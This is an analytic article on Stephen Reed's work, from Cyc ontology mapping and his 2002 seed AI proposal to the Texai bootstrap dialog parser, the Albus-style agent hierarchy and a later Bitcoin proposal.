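# Stephen Reed's Texai project and his views on building friendly AGI

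## Reed's work on Cyc and his route from Cyc to AGI

Stephen L. Reed is a programmer and artificial intelligence researcher who worked for seven years on Cyc, a large store of commonsense knowledge, and then began Texai, an open-source project in artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means a system that can learn and perform most of the tasks that people can. According to The Org's career profile, *Stephen Reed*, he entered the technology industry in 1985 and joined Cycorp, which develops Cyc, in 1999. He managed three projects there for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Reed wrote in *Roadmap for the Texai project* (2007) that he was Cycorp's first manager for one of these, Rapid Knowledge Formation, and that he left the company in August 2006. He brought to Texai a commitment to Cyc's vocabulary and a design for a conversational system that he thought Cycorp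 had proposed but never fully delivered.

### Cyc and OpenCyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He was reacting to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that applied hand-written rules to a narrow subject such as blood infections. Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006), in *Common Sense Reasoning*, retell a story about one such program, built to diagnose skin diseases. A user enters a 1969 Chevrolet as the patient, reports reddish-brown spots on the body, and gets back a diagnosis of measles. The program had no rule that cars don't catch diseases, because no doctor would think to write one down. Lenat concluded that textbooks omit such facts too, and that a program could not understand ordinary text without already having them, so people would have to enter the first large batch by hand.

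The result is a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules written in a formal language that a program can reason with. Cyc's language, CycL, extends the predicate calculus of formal logic. Two of its main relations are `isa`, which places a thing in a collection, and `genls`, which makes one collection part of a larger one. Given that Fido `isa` dog and that dog `genls` mammal, the inference engine (the part of the program that derives new statements from stored ones) concludes that Fido is a mammal. Cycorp's staff group the statements into contexts called microtheories. Statements in one microtheory must agree with each other but may contradict those in another, so vampires can exist in the context for fiction but not in the context for the real world.

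OpenCyc was the part of Cyc that Cycorp released free of charge. Reed posted the project's announcement on its news page, *OpenCyc / News*, on 15 May 2001, and release 0.6, for Linux, on 4 April 2002. Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues (2006) report in *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* that a later version had 47,000 terms and 306,000 assertions, compared with more than 250,000 terms and 2.2 million assertions in the full system. OpenCyc held mostly classifications and definitions. It included the information that a birth mother must be a female animal, for example, but comparatively few of the everyday rules that would let a program draw further conclusions about mothers. Matuszek and colleagues concede that complaints about this have some merit, but argue that the definitions alone contain a good deal of common sense.

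### Mapping other vocabularies into Cyc

An ontology is a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them. Ontology mapping means stating how the terms of one ontology correspond to those of another. Without it, two databases that hold the same facts may be unable to exchange them. *Mapping Ontologies into Cyc* (Reed and Lenat, 2002) describes some fifteen years of linking outside vocabularies to Cyc. Mapping is easy when two terms name the same concept. It is harder when one ontology has a broader concept than the other, when one treats as an event what the other treats as a relation, or when one uses probabilities and the other only true and false.

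For an exact match, Cycorp's staff used this form:

`(synonymousExternalConcept TERM SOURCE STRING)`

It states that the Cyc concept TERM means the same as whatever the outside SOURCE labels with STRING. For a looser match, Reed and Lenat used `overlappingExternalConcept`, with the same three slots. They allow it both when the two meanings overlap almost completely and when the relationship is unclear, so a program that finds an overlap statement can't tell a near-synonym from a doubtful guess. Another predicate covers outside sources that use one label for both a kind of thing and a relation.

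Their simplest example comes from FIPS 10-4, a set of US government codes for foreign countries and their main subdivisions. The code "NZ86" stands for Waikohu, a county in New Zealand, and Cyc had no term for the place. The staff created one, `Waikohu-CountyNewZealand`, and tied it to the code:

`(synonymousExternalConcept Waikohu-CountyNewZealand FIPS10-4Information1995 "NZ86")`

The source also gave the county's location, so they added a second statement:

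`(geopoliticalSubdivision NewZealand Waikohu-CountyNewZealand)`

After that, anything in Cyc about subdivisions of countries also applied to Waikohu. The mapping statements for the 1995 codes went into a separate microtheory. If the government revised the codes, Cycorp could add another microtheory for the new edition without changing the old one.

The staff matched Cyc's term for the inferior mesenteric vein to a heading in the National Library of Medicine's thesaurus, then classified the vein as a kind of directed path. The inference engine could then treat the vein as part of a network with a direction of flow, which a list of subject headings does not support. Reed and Lenat give the following counts for the thesaurus and other sources.

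| Outside source | What it contains | What Cycorp linked or imported |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 10-4 | Codes for countries and their subdivisions | 3,418 terms |
| WordNet 1.6 | Over 130,000 English words and phrases, grouped by meaning | Over 12,000 Cyc terms |
| Open Directory | Over 400,000 classes of web topics | Over 10,000 classes, later removed |
| Medical Subject Headings | The National Library of Medicine's thesaurus | 252 terms |
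| SENSUS | A general ontology of 70,000 terms | 201 terms |
| CIA World Factbook 1997 | Geography, economics and government by country | Over 5,900 facts |

The removal of the Open Directory links is probably the most instructive result in the paper. Open Directory's editors constantly reorganized their categories without keeping the old identifiers. Each reorganization broke links that Cycorp's staff had made with a purpose-built tool, and the repair work grew until Reed and Lenat called it insurmountable. WordNet's identifiers also changed between versions, but WordNet came with a utility for converting old identifiers into new ones, and Cycorp kept those links. So the survival of a mapping depended heavily on how the other ontology's maintainers handled identifier changes, and Cyc's sophistication did little to help.

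Cyc's common sense did help catch errors. At a workshop for the US Army's intelligence command, Cycorp's staff fed Cyc the output of software that picks names out of text and labels them as people, places and so on. One record labeled "Algerian" as a place. Cyc's parser interpreted the word as a kind of person, and Cyc's constraints then blocked the mapping because the inference engine could prove that no person is a country. In Cyc's hierarchy, a person is a primate, a placental mammal and, several levels up, a living thing, while an independent country is a country, a geopolitical entity, an organization and finally an artifact. Cyc also had a rule that nothing is both a living thing and an artifact, so the proof didn't need a specific rule about Algerians, or even one about people and countries.

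But a check for contradictions can miss omitted information. In another record from the same workshop, the parser recovered only the concept of an automobile from the phrase "car full of explosives". "Automobile" violates no constraint, so the check would find no error, even though an intelligence analyst would have lost the part that mattered.

### Replacing the ontologist with a conversation

All of this mapping needed ontologists, people trained in formal logic who could write CycL. Reed and Lenat identify that need as the bottleneck. In *KRAKEN*, Cycorp's final report on its Rapid Knowledge Formation work, Matthews (2004) explains that the process was laborious because an ontologist had to learn each new subject from an expert and then translate it into logic by hand.

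The remedy was software that questions the expert in English and writes the CycL itself. In an example from Reed and Lenat, an expert types that "TR1" can kill people. The program then asks whether TR1 can also kill a broader group, such as primates or mammals, and whether it kills by infection, by wounding or in some other way. The answers place the new term among concepts that Cyc already has. Matthews uses an invented example to show how the same technique could resolve ambiguity. If a user asked "Do Americans eat dogs?", the program would ask whether the user meant the animal or the hot dog, and then perhaps whether the user meant all Americans or only some.

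DARPA's project ran from 2000 to 2004, and three other people managed Cycorp's part after Reed, so its later results are only partly his. In the first year, graduate students in molecular biology entered passages from an undergraduate textbook. The textbook turned out to be full of metaphor, though Cycorp's team had expected a hard science to offer clear, objective facts. Its writers described molecules as though they acted on purpose, and CycL's constraints forbid applying terms for deliberate action to inanimate things. In the second year, after the attacks of September 11, the project turned to military planning. Two officers spent a week describing battle plans and writing rules to criticize them. They wrote several good rules, but the work was not easy, because the program presented questions one at a time and many were irrelevant.

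One of those experts, Kerry Hines, then sketched how analysts actually work through a problem, and Cycorp built a diagram tool based on the sketch. Each question in the diagram inherits the context set by the questions before it, so the expert doesn't have to restate every precondition in every rule. By the end, according to Matthews, most of what experts entered could go directly into the knowledge base.

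That is a real advance on having an ontologist retype everything, but the claim comes from Cycorp's account of its own system, and Cycorp also ran the third-year evaluation. Matthews acknowledges that the project only tried to let experts do the work of people with some training in logic, which is less demanding than an ontologist's job. Matthews also acknowledges that the parser handled simple sentences fairly well but could not yet connect a pronoun to something in an earlier sentence or handle most ordinary English.

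Reed meanwhile planned to automate the mapping too. *Cycorp Intent of Work* (Reed 2002), a plan dated 27 November 2002, proposed a tool to map ontologies written in DARPA's markup language for web data to Cyc. The tool would first parse the name of each outside term and list the Cyc concepts it might match. It would then compare the structure of the two ontologies to find matches that names alone had missed. For example, if the tool had already matched the outside terms for "vehicle" and "truck", a term between them in the outside hierarchy would probably correspond to a concept between them in Cyc. Reed wanted to run the tool with a "goal-oriented hierarchical control structure" capable of machine learning and of reasoning about itself. He later made this idea the basis of Texai's agents.

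The same plan included a translator between outside ontologies, with Cyc as the intermediate step. Connecting n ontologies directly requires people to write a mapping for each pair, or n(n − 1)/2 mappings, whereas connecting each one to Cyc requires only n. For the 32 ontologies Cycorp had imported for one military experiment, that means 32 mappings instead of 496. However, the translations depend on the quality of the mappings. Exact matches can be chained safely, but two outside terms can each overlap the same Cyc concept and have nothing in common with each other. Reed set no accuracy target for any of these tools. Under "Metrics" he counted ontologies imported and copies of OpenCyc downloaded.

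### The seed AI proposal of May 2002

Reed also presented Cyc to a very different audience on SL4, a 2000s mailing list about superhuman AI where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was a leading voice. The name refers to "shock level 4" on a scale of how startling people find future technologies, a level that *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* links to superhuman intelligence. List members commonly used Yudkowsky's terms "seed AI" and "Friendly AI". A seed AI is designed to improve its own design repeatedly. LessWrong's *Seed AI* page describes one that would start with minimal intelligence and reach the human level or beyond by rewriting its own code many times. A Friendly AI, which Yudkowsky (2001) described at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, has goals designed to be, and to remain, benevolent to humans. Keeping the goals benevolent is the hard part for a seed AI, since any round of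 rewriting might alter them.

When Reed joined the SL4 list, a member asked for details of Cycorp's claim to be working on "a real AI". His reply, posted on 20 May 2002, was unusually frank for an employee describing his company's product. He started from the project's assumption that commonsense knowledge and an expressive logical language are the foundation of an AI. Cyc then had over 100,000 terms, over 10,000 relationships and over a million facts. It also had a lexicon of 10,000 English terms, enough to parse some simple sentences, and a planner that a Cycorp security product used to find ways into a computer network. Its inference engine accepted very expressive statements, but Reed explained that, as a result, a user could give it all the relevant facts and rules and still get no answer. He also acknowledged that an average of ten assertions per term fell far short of what an AI needs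 to know about a concept.

By Reed's account, Cyc in 2002 was a large body of knowledge attached to a program that only responded to questions. He said it lacked reinforcement learning (learning from reward and failure), goal-directed behavior, tasks that it started by itself, robust understanding of natural language, self-modifying code and "many other aspects of AI".

Reed nonetheless sketched a path from there to a seed AI, at some unspecified time in the future. Cycorp would:

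1. extend Cyc's vocabulary so that it could represent Cyc's own behavior;
2. introduce behavior governed by the content of the knowledge base;
3. elaborate that behavior until it became the seed AI.

The first two steps complement each other. Ordinarily a program's code determines its behavior, and the program cannot reason about that code. If the knowledge base instead contains the statements that control behavior, and the inference engine can reason about them, the system could in principle revise how it works by revising those statements. Cycorp had modest versions of this already or soon after. For instance, Matthews reports that rules in the knowledge base determined which concepts KRAKEN showed to a user.

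The third step states a goal but gives no method for reaching it. A system that rewrites itself needs some way to tell whether a change was an improvement. The obvious candidates are learning from results and pursuing goals, and Reed listed both among the things Cyc lacked. He also said nothing in the post about keeping such a system friendly. He wrote that Cycorp's researchers "(naturally)" believed the knowledge base was the key. Others never accepted this, and Liu, in the obituary *Cyc*, finds no evidence of general intelligence after 40 years and 30 million rules. Reed himself was soon looking for what was missing. In a later SL4 post, *Albus / NIST / RMA*, he recommended the work of the robotics researcher James Albus and hoped for a plan to give Cyc more intelligent behaviors.

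Reed told the list that OpenCyc would include all of this for them to examine and extend. He wrote that one motive for publishing it was to encourage a single reference vocabulary for common sense, and he was especially interested in one that different AI systems could use to share knowledge. OpenCyc did not lead to such a vocabulary. In November 2002 Reed reported over 30,000 downloads and expected more than 100,000 in 2003 alone. Bergman (2017), in *Fare Thee Well, OpenCyc*, estimates at least 60,000, and perhaps more than 100,000, over the project's whole life. The last version, in 2012, had about 239,000 concepts. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in March 2017, saying that people confused it with the company's other versions of Cyc. Bergman suspected deeper reasons, including long-standing tension inside the company over having a free version at all, and he noted that key early advocates, including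 Reed, had left. Some of the content survives in *NextKB*, an openly licensed knowledge base from the Qualitative Reasoning Group at Northwestern University.

### Leaving Cycorp

A year before he left Cycorp, Reed wrote on SL4 that he now believed AGI would take a large integrated team (Reed, 2005, *Re: Development models*). Before 1999 he had hoped that one motivated person could assemble an AGI from published research and open-source software, but six years among Cycorp's roughly 50 staff had changed his mind. He wrote that the work needed inference programmers, linguists, philosophers and several other kinds of specialist, and that a lone inventor could get trapped in any one of those fields.

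Eleven months later he was no longer at the company and was starting his own project. His posts of December 2007 suggest how he may have reconciled this with his earlier view, although he doesn't address it directly. Reed wanted software that could learn from a much wider group of people than "programmers, logicians and philosophers". If that worked, the people teaching it would supply much of what a large staff supplied at Cycorp. He would still have to write some knowledge by hand to get the system started, mostly about verbs and the events they describe.

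Reed took the design from Cycorp's original proposal for Rapid Knowledge Formation and added improvements of his own. He wrote that what Cycorp delivered was much narrower, fitted to the subjects DARPA had chosen for its tests, and that Cycorp had not really deployed it afterwards. Matthews's account supports the first complaint, since it describes how each year's test subject shaped that year's tools. The second complaint is too strong if it covers the individual components, because Cycorp reused the project's language software in a terrorism database and in a system that answered chemistry questions. It is more accurate if it refers only to the general English conversation that Lenat had proposed in 2000, which was the part Reed set out to build.

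## How Texai was meant to learn English from its mentors

Reed (2009) described this conversation system in detail in *Bootstrap Dialog*, a paper for the second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence. He took the general idea from Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that researchers simulate a child's mind and then educate it. In Texai, people whom Reed calls mentors teach an agent through conversation in English.

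Reed planned to first write a controlled language by hand, a deliberately small set of English words and grammar rules. Mentors would then use it to teach the system the rest of its vocabulary and grammar, and later to teach it skills. Reed called the starting system a bootstrap dialog system. In 2007 he hypothesized that a "sufficiently expressive bootstrap vocabulary" would let the system acquire the remaining words through dialog. That depends on whether mentors can use the starting language to talk about English itself, for example, to explain what a word means or which sentences a rule covers. If they can't, the programmer has to keep adding rules by hand, much as Cycorp's ontologists did.

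Mike Tintner, a member of an AGI mailing list, objected that people don't learn this way. Children start with short sentences about what is in front of them, such as "John eat", and only slowly reach abstract ones. Reed (2008) replied that he wanted adult competence within a very limited set of constructions, not childlike behavior. His 2009 paper contains a partial answer to Tintner, although he doesn't present it as one. Texai would also start with what it could perceive directly, which was language. Reed postponed grounding most concepts, that is, connecting them to physical perception. But a program that communicates by text can perceive and produce utterances, so its first grounded concepts would be those of English grammar and vocabulary, along with some notion of the mentors who type to it.

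### The knowledge it started with

Reed stored Texai's knowledge in RDF, a standard format for statements of subject, predicate and object. From OpenCyc he kept only simple terms and statements relating two of them, each with its context. He then added three sources of information about English words. Reed gives these sizes:

| Component | Contents | RDF statements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCyc | About 130,000 terms for classes and individual things | 640,110 |
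| WordNet 2.1 | About 113,000 sets of synonyms | 4,134,543 |
| Wiktionary | A volunteer-written dictionary, as of September 2007 | 3,330,020 |
| CMU Pronouncing Dictionary | Pronunciations of over 125,000 word forms | 3,772,770 |
| Merged Texai lexicon | The three word sources combined, with links to OpenCyc | 10,407,390 |

Reed used WordNet as the framework for the merged lexicon. He added Wiktionary's word senses where they didn't conflict with WordNet's, and attached a pronunciation to each matching word form.

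Most of Texai's ten million statements concerned words, and many only recorded how words sound. Only about 12,000 of WordNet's synonym sets had a link to an OpenCyc term. For the other 100,000 or so, roughly nine in ten, Texai had an English definition but no concept it could reason with. Reed wanted mentors to supply the relevant missing links through conversation, and to create new terms where OpenCyc had none. At one link a minute, 100,000 links would take about 1,700 hours, which is feasible for a large group of volunteers, but Cycorp's experience with ontology mapping suggests that many links would take much longer.

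### Grammar rules that work in both directions

Texai uses a construction grammar, in which each rule pairs a form of words with a meaning. An idiom can have its own rule, so the grammar can give "on the table" the meaning "subject to negotiation" without deriving it from "on" and "table".

Reed took the format of his rules from Fluid Construction Grammar, a system for understanding and producing sentences. Van Eecke and Beuls explain in *Syntax and Semantics of FCG* how a more recent version does both with the same rules. Each rule has one set of conditions for comprehension and another for production. In comprehension, a rule for "mouse" checks for the word and adds the concept, and in production it does the reverse. This suited Reed, since one of his requirements in 2007 was that the system should understand anything it could say.

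For the English constructions themselves, Reed used Double R Grammar, a theory by Jerry Ball. One of its main units is the object referring expression, such as "the table", which picks out a thing. A situation referring expression relates such things to each other, usually through a verb. One of the rules in Reed's paper amounts to this:

`Preposition + ObjectReferringExpression → PredicatePreposition`

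A preposition such as "on" has two empty slots, one for the thing that is on something and one for the thing it is on. When "the table" follows "on", the rule puts the table in the second slot and leaves the first open for the book.

The standard engine for Fluid Construction Grammar tries one rule after another and goes back to an earlier point when it gets stuck. Reed wanted a parser that took words strictly from left to right and never went back, partly because he thought people read that way and partly to avoid generating too many alternatives. He therefore let rules match in part. After "on", the rule above is half matched and still needs an object. If a required part doesn't appear where it should, the parser drops that interpretation. Reed also allowed rules to have optional parts, so he needed far fewer rules.

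### Parsing "the book is on the table"

A parser that can't go back has to carry several interpretations forward. In Reed's example, "book" can mean a bound volume or a sheaf of paper such as a matchbook. "Is" has two meanings, and there are three possibilities beginning at "on": an operating device, a position on a surface, or the idiom about negotiation. Combined freely, these would give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 interpretations of a six-word sentence. Reed's parser keeps only a fixed number of the best, for example four, and returns the highest-scoring one at the end. It can therefore permanently lose a correct interpretation that scores badly at first.

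The scoring uses spreading activation, a method of searching a network of linked concepts. The program activates some starting concepts, then spreads that activation along the links to their neighbors, weakening it with distance. Reed used two versions of the method, one after the other.

The first looks for connections between the sentence and what the speakers already know. Suppose they both know of a room, and the knowledge base records that rooms typically contain furniture and that a table is furniture. Activation spreads from "room" and "table" and meets at "furniture". The program adds this connection to the information it will use for scoring, as evidence that the room and the table are related. The search stops after a few links to avoid weak associations.

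The second version comes from the psychologist Walter Kintsch's theory of reading comprehension. Its network consists of whole statements, including those from competing interpretations. Statements that mention the same term strengthen each other, while statements from conflicting interpretations weaken each other. The program recalculates the activation scores until they settle, and the interpretation that best fits the context should end up with the highest score.

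Reed lists the ten statements in the network at the point where the parser has read only "the book". Four belong to the bound-volume interpretation and four to the matchbook interpretation. The two sets differ only in the object's type. Both describe a single object that was already introduced in the conversation and has the same role there. The remaining two statements are prior knowledge, one about a table and one about a book. The known book is a bound volume, so it shares a term with the first interpretation and none with the second. Under Reed's linking rule, that one connection has to decide between the two interpretations.

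This shows how the scoring works, but it is an easy case because Reed had already told the program about a book of the right kind. He doesn't show a similar network for "on the table", where the program has to infer the relevant object from the room. He also introduces the facts about rooms and furniture with "suppose", so the example isn't evidence that Texai's knowledge base contained them.

The method depends heavily on the facts in the knowledge base. In the exchange with Tintner, Reed considered a story in which a man sits down in a carriage and sees his reflection in the window. He expected activation from "window" to favor a railroad carriage over a horse-drawn one, provided the knowledge base implied that railroad carriages have windows and that typical modern horse-drawn carriages don't. If someone had also entered the fact that some horse-drawn carriages have windows, the clue would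 be much weaker. Reed said he wasn't giving such stories much attention yet, because the system first had to learn from mentors.

Reed used activation instead of logical proof because it was faster. He wrote that an inference engine could deduce that a room probably has a table, but not quickly enough during a conversation. He proposed running the deductions in advance and storing the results as links. His software activated 20,000 nodes in 24 milliseconds on a single processor thread. He later hoped to parse controlled English faster than a human, whose speed he put at five words per second. That speed allows 200 milliseconds per word, enough for about eight activations of that size if applying grammar rules took no time. The target therefore looks plausible for activation, though Reed gives no measured speed for the whole parser.

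### Producing a sentence

To speak, the program starts with a set of statements to communicate. It groups them by subject and uses a rule of thumb to choose one subject for the sentence. It then applies the grammar rules in the production direction, generating words from left to right. When no more rules match, it brings in the next group of statements. Among alternative wordings, it favors fewer words, words already used for the same meaning, and words the listener probably knows.

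Reed also designed a separate record of what each user believes, so that Texai would avoid telling people what they already knew. For each conversation, Texai keeps a list of utterances, recording each one's speaker, text and meaning, along with the speaker's preferred word senses. Reed intended Texai to learn by reinforcement how many past utterances to keep and how quickly their importance should fade.

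Before the program sends a sentence, it parses it using the current context and its record of the user's beliefs. This should catch some ambiguity. For example, if the program wants to say that a proposal is "on the table" and there is a real table in the room, it might find that the phrase can be read literally. The check can't catch mistakes in the grammar rules, however, because the program uses the same rules to write and check the sentence.

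### From definitions to skills

Reed planned to hand-code only the most basic constructions. Mentors would then teach Texai the constructions it needed to read the definitions in WordNet and Wiktionary, and the program would convert those definitions into logic. He acknowledged that defining words with other words might seem circular and shallow. But he argued that this would be enough to answer questions better than an existing search engine could on the same texts, and that it might reasonably be expected to be enough for the next step, learning skills by being taught. He offers no evidence for the second claim, which is much stronger than the first, because a program can use a definition of "drive" to answer a question about driving without getting any closer to being able to drive.

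Grammar lessons would begin with simple, fixed dialogs in which the program asks for the meaning of an idiom. Reed had not settled how a mentor would enter that meaning. He initially thought of accepting RDF, which would limit the first mentors to people who could write formal statements. This is close to the bottleneck he had hoped to remove, and he left the search for a better method to future experiments. Once Texai had the vocabulary to discuss its own grammar rules, mentors could teach it more complicated ones. It would first need to be able to explain why a rule had succeeded or failed on a particular sentence. Reed's parser already kept its tree of interpretations after each parse for this purpose.

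### The imagined lesson

Reed ends the paper with an example of the kind of conversation he had in mind. He wrote this planned use case to illustrate a hypothesis that "future experiments" would explore.

A mentor asks whether Texai understands "The book is on neuroscience". Texai says it doesn't fully understand, because neuroscience isn't a physical location. The mentor explains that the book is about neuroscience. Texai asks whether it can extend this to any scientific field, such as astronomy, and then to something more general, such as deep space. The mentor agrees both times and adds that any topic will do. Texai then asks whether "the book is on Mars" could mean either that the book is physically on Mars or that it is about Mars, and the mentor says yes.

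Later the mentor asks about "the book is on fire". Texai answers that it understands this to mean the book is about fire. The mentor says a more common interpretation is that the book is burning. Texai asks whether this also covers other kinds of decomposition, such as rot, and the mentor says no.

Texai also misreads "the book is on my to-do list" as meaning that the book is about to-do lists. The mentor explains that the book is an item on the list. Texai objects that, according to Wiktionary, a to-do list contains tasks, and a book is not a task. The mentor says that this is metonymy, the use of one thing's name for something related to it. Here "the book" means the task of reading it. Texai then restates the sentence correctly.

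In this lesson, Texai sensibly asks how far each new rule extends instead of guessing, and it states its interpretation so that the mentor can correct it. But it detects its first failure only because a book can't be physically located on neuroscience. A book can be about fire without violating any such constraint, so after the mentor has approved the rule for "any topic", Texai misinterprets "on fire" and reports that it understands. Broader rules let the program interpret more sentences, but they also remove some of the failures that would prompt it to ask for help. A trial parse wouldn't help either, because before the correction Texai could have described a book about fire as "on fire" and accepted its own sentence.

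Reed doesn't estimate how many corrections people would have to make. Van Eecke and Beuls write that a realistic grammar for an existing language easily has over 50,000 constructions. Most of these are for words and word forms, which Texai's lexicon could partly supply, but idioms like "on fire" need individual attention. The imagined lesson uses fairly advanced English, including "generalize", "entail" and "metonymy", and requires Texai to have made sense of a Wiktionary definition, so it could only take place after much of the earlier teaching had succeeded.

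### How much Reed built

*Texai English Lexicon Available in RDF* (Reed, 2008) announced the lexicon to linguists in January 2008 as a downloadable file that expanded to over 1 GB. OSDN's *Download List*, a record of the project's software releases, has entries for the incremental version of Fluid Construction Grammar that same month and for the spreading-activation library in March 2008. The March entry is the last, and the list does not include a complete dialog system.

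In September 2008 Reed said he had just spent six weeks rewriting the grammar engine for the third time to fix an unsoundness. By the time of the conference paper, the parser could process the book example and produce diagrams of its work. Texai also had a text chat interface and could generate sentences, though Reed called the part that planned them "rudimentary" and had not yet worked out how to discard poor alternatives during generation. He still planned to add speech. The paper doesn't report accuracy on test sentences, the number of grammar rules or any lessons with an actual mentor. It supports the claim that Reed had built substantial parts of a parser and generator, but it doesn't test whether a small hand-coded subset of English can grow into a large one.

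A 2012 speaker biography on the event site Sched still described the bootstrap dialog system as what Reed would "first construct". The project's page on SourceForge (2006), an open-source software host, now describes Texai as "Inactive RDF lexicon files".

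## Texai as a hierarchy of agents, and Reed's later blockchain work

The dialog system was the first stage of Texai. In the roadmap thread of December 2007, Reed wrote that an "Albus (hierarchical control) Network" would follow it, and that people would teach the network's nodes in English. James Albus designed robot control systems at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A hierarchical control system is a tree of controllers in which each level sets goals for the level below and receives reports from it.

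### How Albus's hierarchy works

Albus (1991), in *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, where appropriate action is whatever makes success more likely. For a machine, he added, the designers, programmers and operators typically decide what counts as success. He compared the layers of controllers to command posts in an army. Each controller, or node, has four kinds of module:

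- Sensory processing compares sensor readings with what the node expected, and picks out objects and events.
- The world model holds the node's best estimate of the state of the world and predicts what will happen next.
- Value judgment works out the costs, risks and benefits of situations and plans.
- Behavior generation selects goals, makes plans and carries them out.

Planning is a loop between these modules. Behavior generation proposes actions, the world model predicts the result, and value judgment scores it. Behavior generation adopts the plan with the best score. It divides the job among the nodes below, and each node's share into steps, which it sends as commands. While a step is under way, the node keeps comparing the current situation with the step's goal and issues commands to close the gap. If the step fails, the node switches at once to a prepared emergency step while it works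 on a new plan.

Suppose someone tells a household robot to fetch a cup. The table uses Albus's four lowest levels. The times are invented, but they follow his rule that each level plans about ten times further ahead than the one below.

| Level | Command it receives | How far ahead it plans |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fetch the cup | 50 seconds |
| 3 | Drive to the table | 5 seconds |
| 2 | Curve left around the chair | 0.5 seconds |
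| 1 | Turn at this speed | 0.05 seconds |

If someone moves the chair, level 3 finds another route. Level 4 can keep its plan because the plan only requires the robot to reach the table. But if a locked door blocks every route, level 3 reports failure, and level 4 might look for a different cup. If the shorter of two routes passes close to a vase, value judgment weighs the time saved against the risk.

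Albus's full example has seven levels. The shortest control interval at the bottom is three milliseconds, and the longest planning horizon at the top is one day. He gave two main reasons for making each level about ten times slower than the one below. The first, from control theory, is that nested control loops tend to become unstable if they run at similar speeds. The second is that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps.

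A numerical example illustrates the second reason. With two options at each of 1,000 steps, a single planner would face 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Three levels of planners, each looking ten steps ahead, would need 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 plans. With two options per step again, each plan has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates, for a total of 113,664. However, the upper levels choose between outlines, so they can miss a plan whose advantages appear only in the details.

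The tree can change. Each node has links to several possible supervisors but takes commands from only one at a time, so an arm can belong to the manipulation system while the robot grasps something and to the locomotion system while it climbs.

NIST had used versions of this architecture for 13 years in laboratory robots, factory automation, and undersea and army vehicles, which is decent evidence for the lower levels. Albus relied much more on argument for the top three levels, which cover an individual's dealings with small groups, with several groups and with the world as a whole. He acknowledged that few of his theorems were proven. In *RCS*, Albus and Barbera later described the system as designed for any level of intelligence up to and including human level, but this is a design aim, not a result.

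### What Reed hoped Cyc would gain

Reed came across Albus's work while he was still at Cycorp. In an SL4 post on 29 June 2002, he wrote that he now had three books on the architecture, and he especially recommended the textbook *Intelligent Systems*. He saw the work as an ambitious attempt to turn a robot control system into a generally intelligent one. The amount of background material that Albus and co-author Alexander Meystel supplied persuaded him that "AGI may well come out of NIST" if the rest of the world did nothing. Given that condition, he was praising NIST's direction rather than predicting that it would beat everyone else.

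Reed didn't want to use NIST's own software because the downloadable version mostly handled communication between programs and lacked the planner and other sophisticated reasoning he considered important. Cyc already had those, and Albus's loop had a place for abilities Cyc still lacked, such as goal-directed behavior and learning from reward. Reed was therefore preparing a presentation to persuade Cycorp to build the architecture itself, with Cyc's reasoning and knowledge representation in place of NIST's. He warned that he might not succeed, because the design was very different from what Cyc did at the time.

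In theory, Cyc's knowledge base could serve as a world model, and its planner could help generate behavior. But a controller needs an answer before its next cycle, and Cyc's inference engine could not always produce one in time. Cyc would probably have suited the slow upper levels much better than the fast lower ones. Cycorp would also have had to work out what value judgment meant for a program whose world consisted mostly of statements.

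Reed kept the idea in his plan for the ontology mapping tool that November and then in Texai. He later wrote for Wikipedia about hierarchical control systems and illustrated the subject.

### Agencies, proxies and a shared cloud

In his 2009 conference paper, Reed applied Albus's hierarchical architecture to Texai. He planned a huge number of skilled agents spread over many computers. The agents would belong to agencies, each with a mission, and the hierarchy would coordinate them. Users could talk to a shared copy of Texai over the network or download their own copy for better performance. Every copy would be part of one cloud, with "no isolated instances".

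Each agent would keep the knowledge it was currently using locally, and the cloud would store encrypted copies of it on several machines, so the failure of one computer would not erase what a mentor had taught. Encryption would protect the stored copies from the machines' owners, but it gives less protection on the computer where an agent runs, because the agent has to decrypt its knowledge to reason with it.

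Reed hoped to recruit many volunteer mentors by having human organizations adopt Texai. Each member would have one or more agents as proxies for the member's roles. In a hypothetical sports club whose treasurer also coaches a team, one agent would learn the treasurer's job, including which expenses need a second signature, and another would learn the coaching job. The person who knew each job best would have a practical reason to teach it. Having separate agents would also fit Albus's rule that a node obeys one supervisor at a time, because the treasurer's agent could take its goals from the club's committee and the coach's agent from the head coach.

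He contrasted this with Novamente, an AGI project he associated with the researcher Ben Goertzel. Novamente also planned to educate an artificial child, but not only through English conversation.

Albus's theory gives Reed's approach some support. Albus thought that people learn tasks more often from a teacher or instructions than by trial and error. He proposed storing such knowledge in a "task frame", a record of the task's goal, requirements, procedure and expected effects. He also argued that success at complex tasks usually depends more on how much of this knowledge a system has than on how sophisticated its planner is. This is close to Cycorp's view that knowledge comes first, which may help explain why the design appealed to Reed.

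But under the same theory, the hierarchy would need a lot of teaching. In Albus's scheme, every step of a procedure must be a task that the level below already knows. If the treasurer teaches an agent to check the receipt before paying, the lesson is useless until some agent below can check receipts. Mentors would therefore have to teach the lower levels first, or keep interrupting higher-level lessons to do so. Reed's description of the hierarchy is only a few paragraphs long, and he doesn't set out an order of teaching or a way to settle disagreements between mentors.

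Jim Lewis, a member of the mailing list, replied to the 2007 roadmap that such broad approaches seemed overly ambitious and suggested elaborating one component. Reed thought that a compelling dialog system would make the rest of the roadmap more plausible. In February 2008 he added that he wanted Texai eventually to program itself by writing machine code without source code, which he thought might make it about ten times faster. These plans depended on the dialog system, which was unfinished.

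### A Bitcoin network with one mint

In 2012 Sched still listed hierarchical control systems among Reed's interests and described Texai as a startup. In *Bitcoin Cooperative Proof-of-Stake*, Reed (2014) proposed rebuilding Bitcoin around a network of agents. This is the same Stephen L. Reed, because his announcement, *Bitcoin Cooperative Proof-of-Stake whitpaper* (2014), has the same city and email address as the Texai paper.

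Bitcoin's users share a record of payments called the blockchain. In a method called proof of work, computers known as miners compete to add each new block of payments by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. Reed estimated that about $490 million in rewards had gone to mining over the previous year, nearly all of it spent on specialized hardware and electricity. Users also had to wait about an hour before they could be fairly sure that a payment was final.

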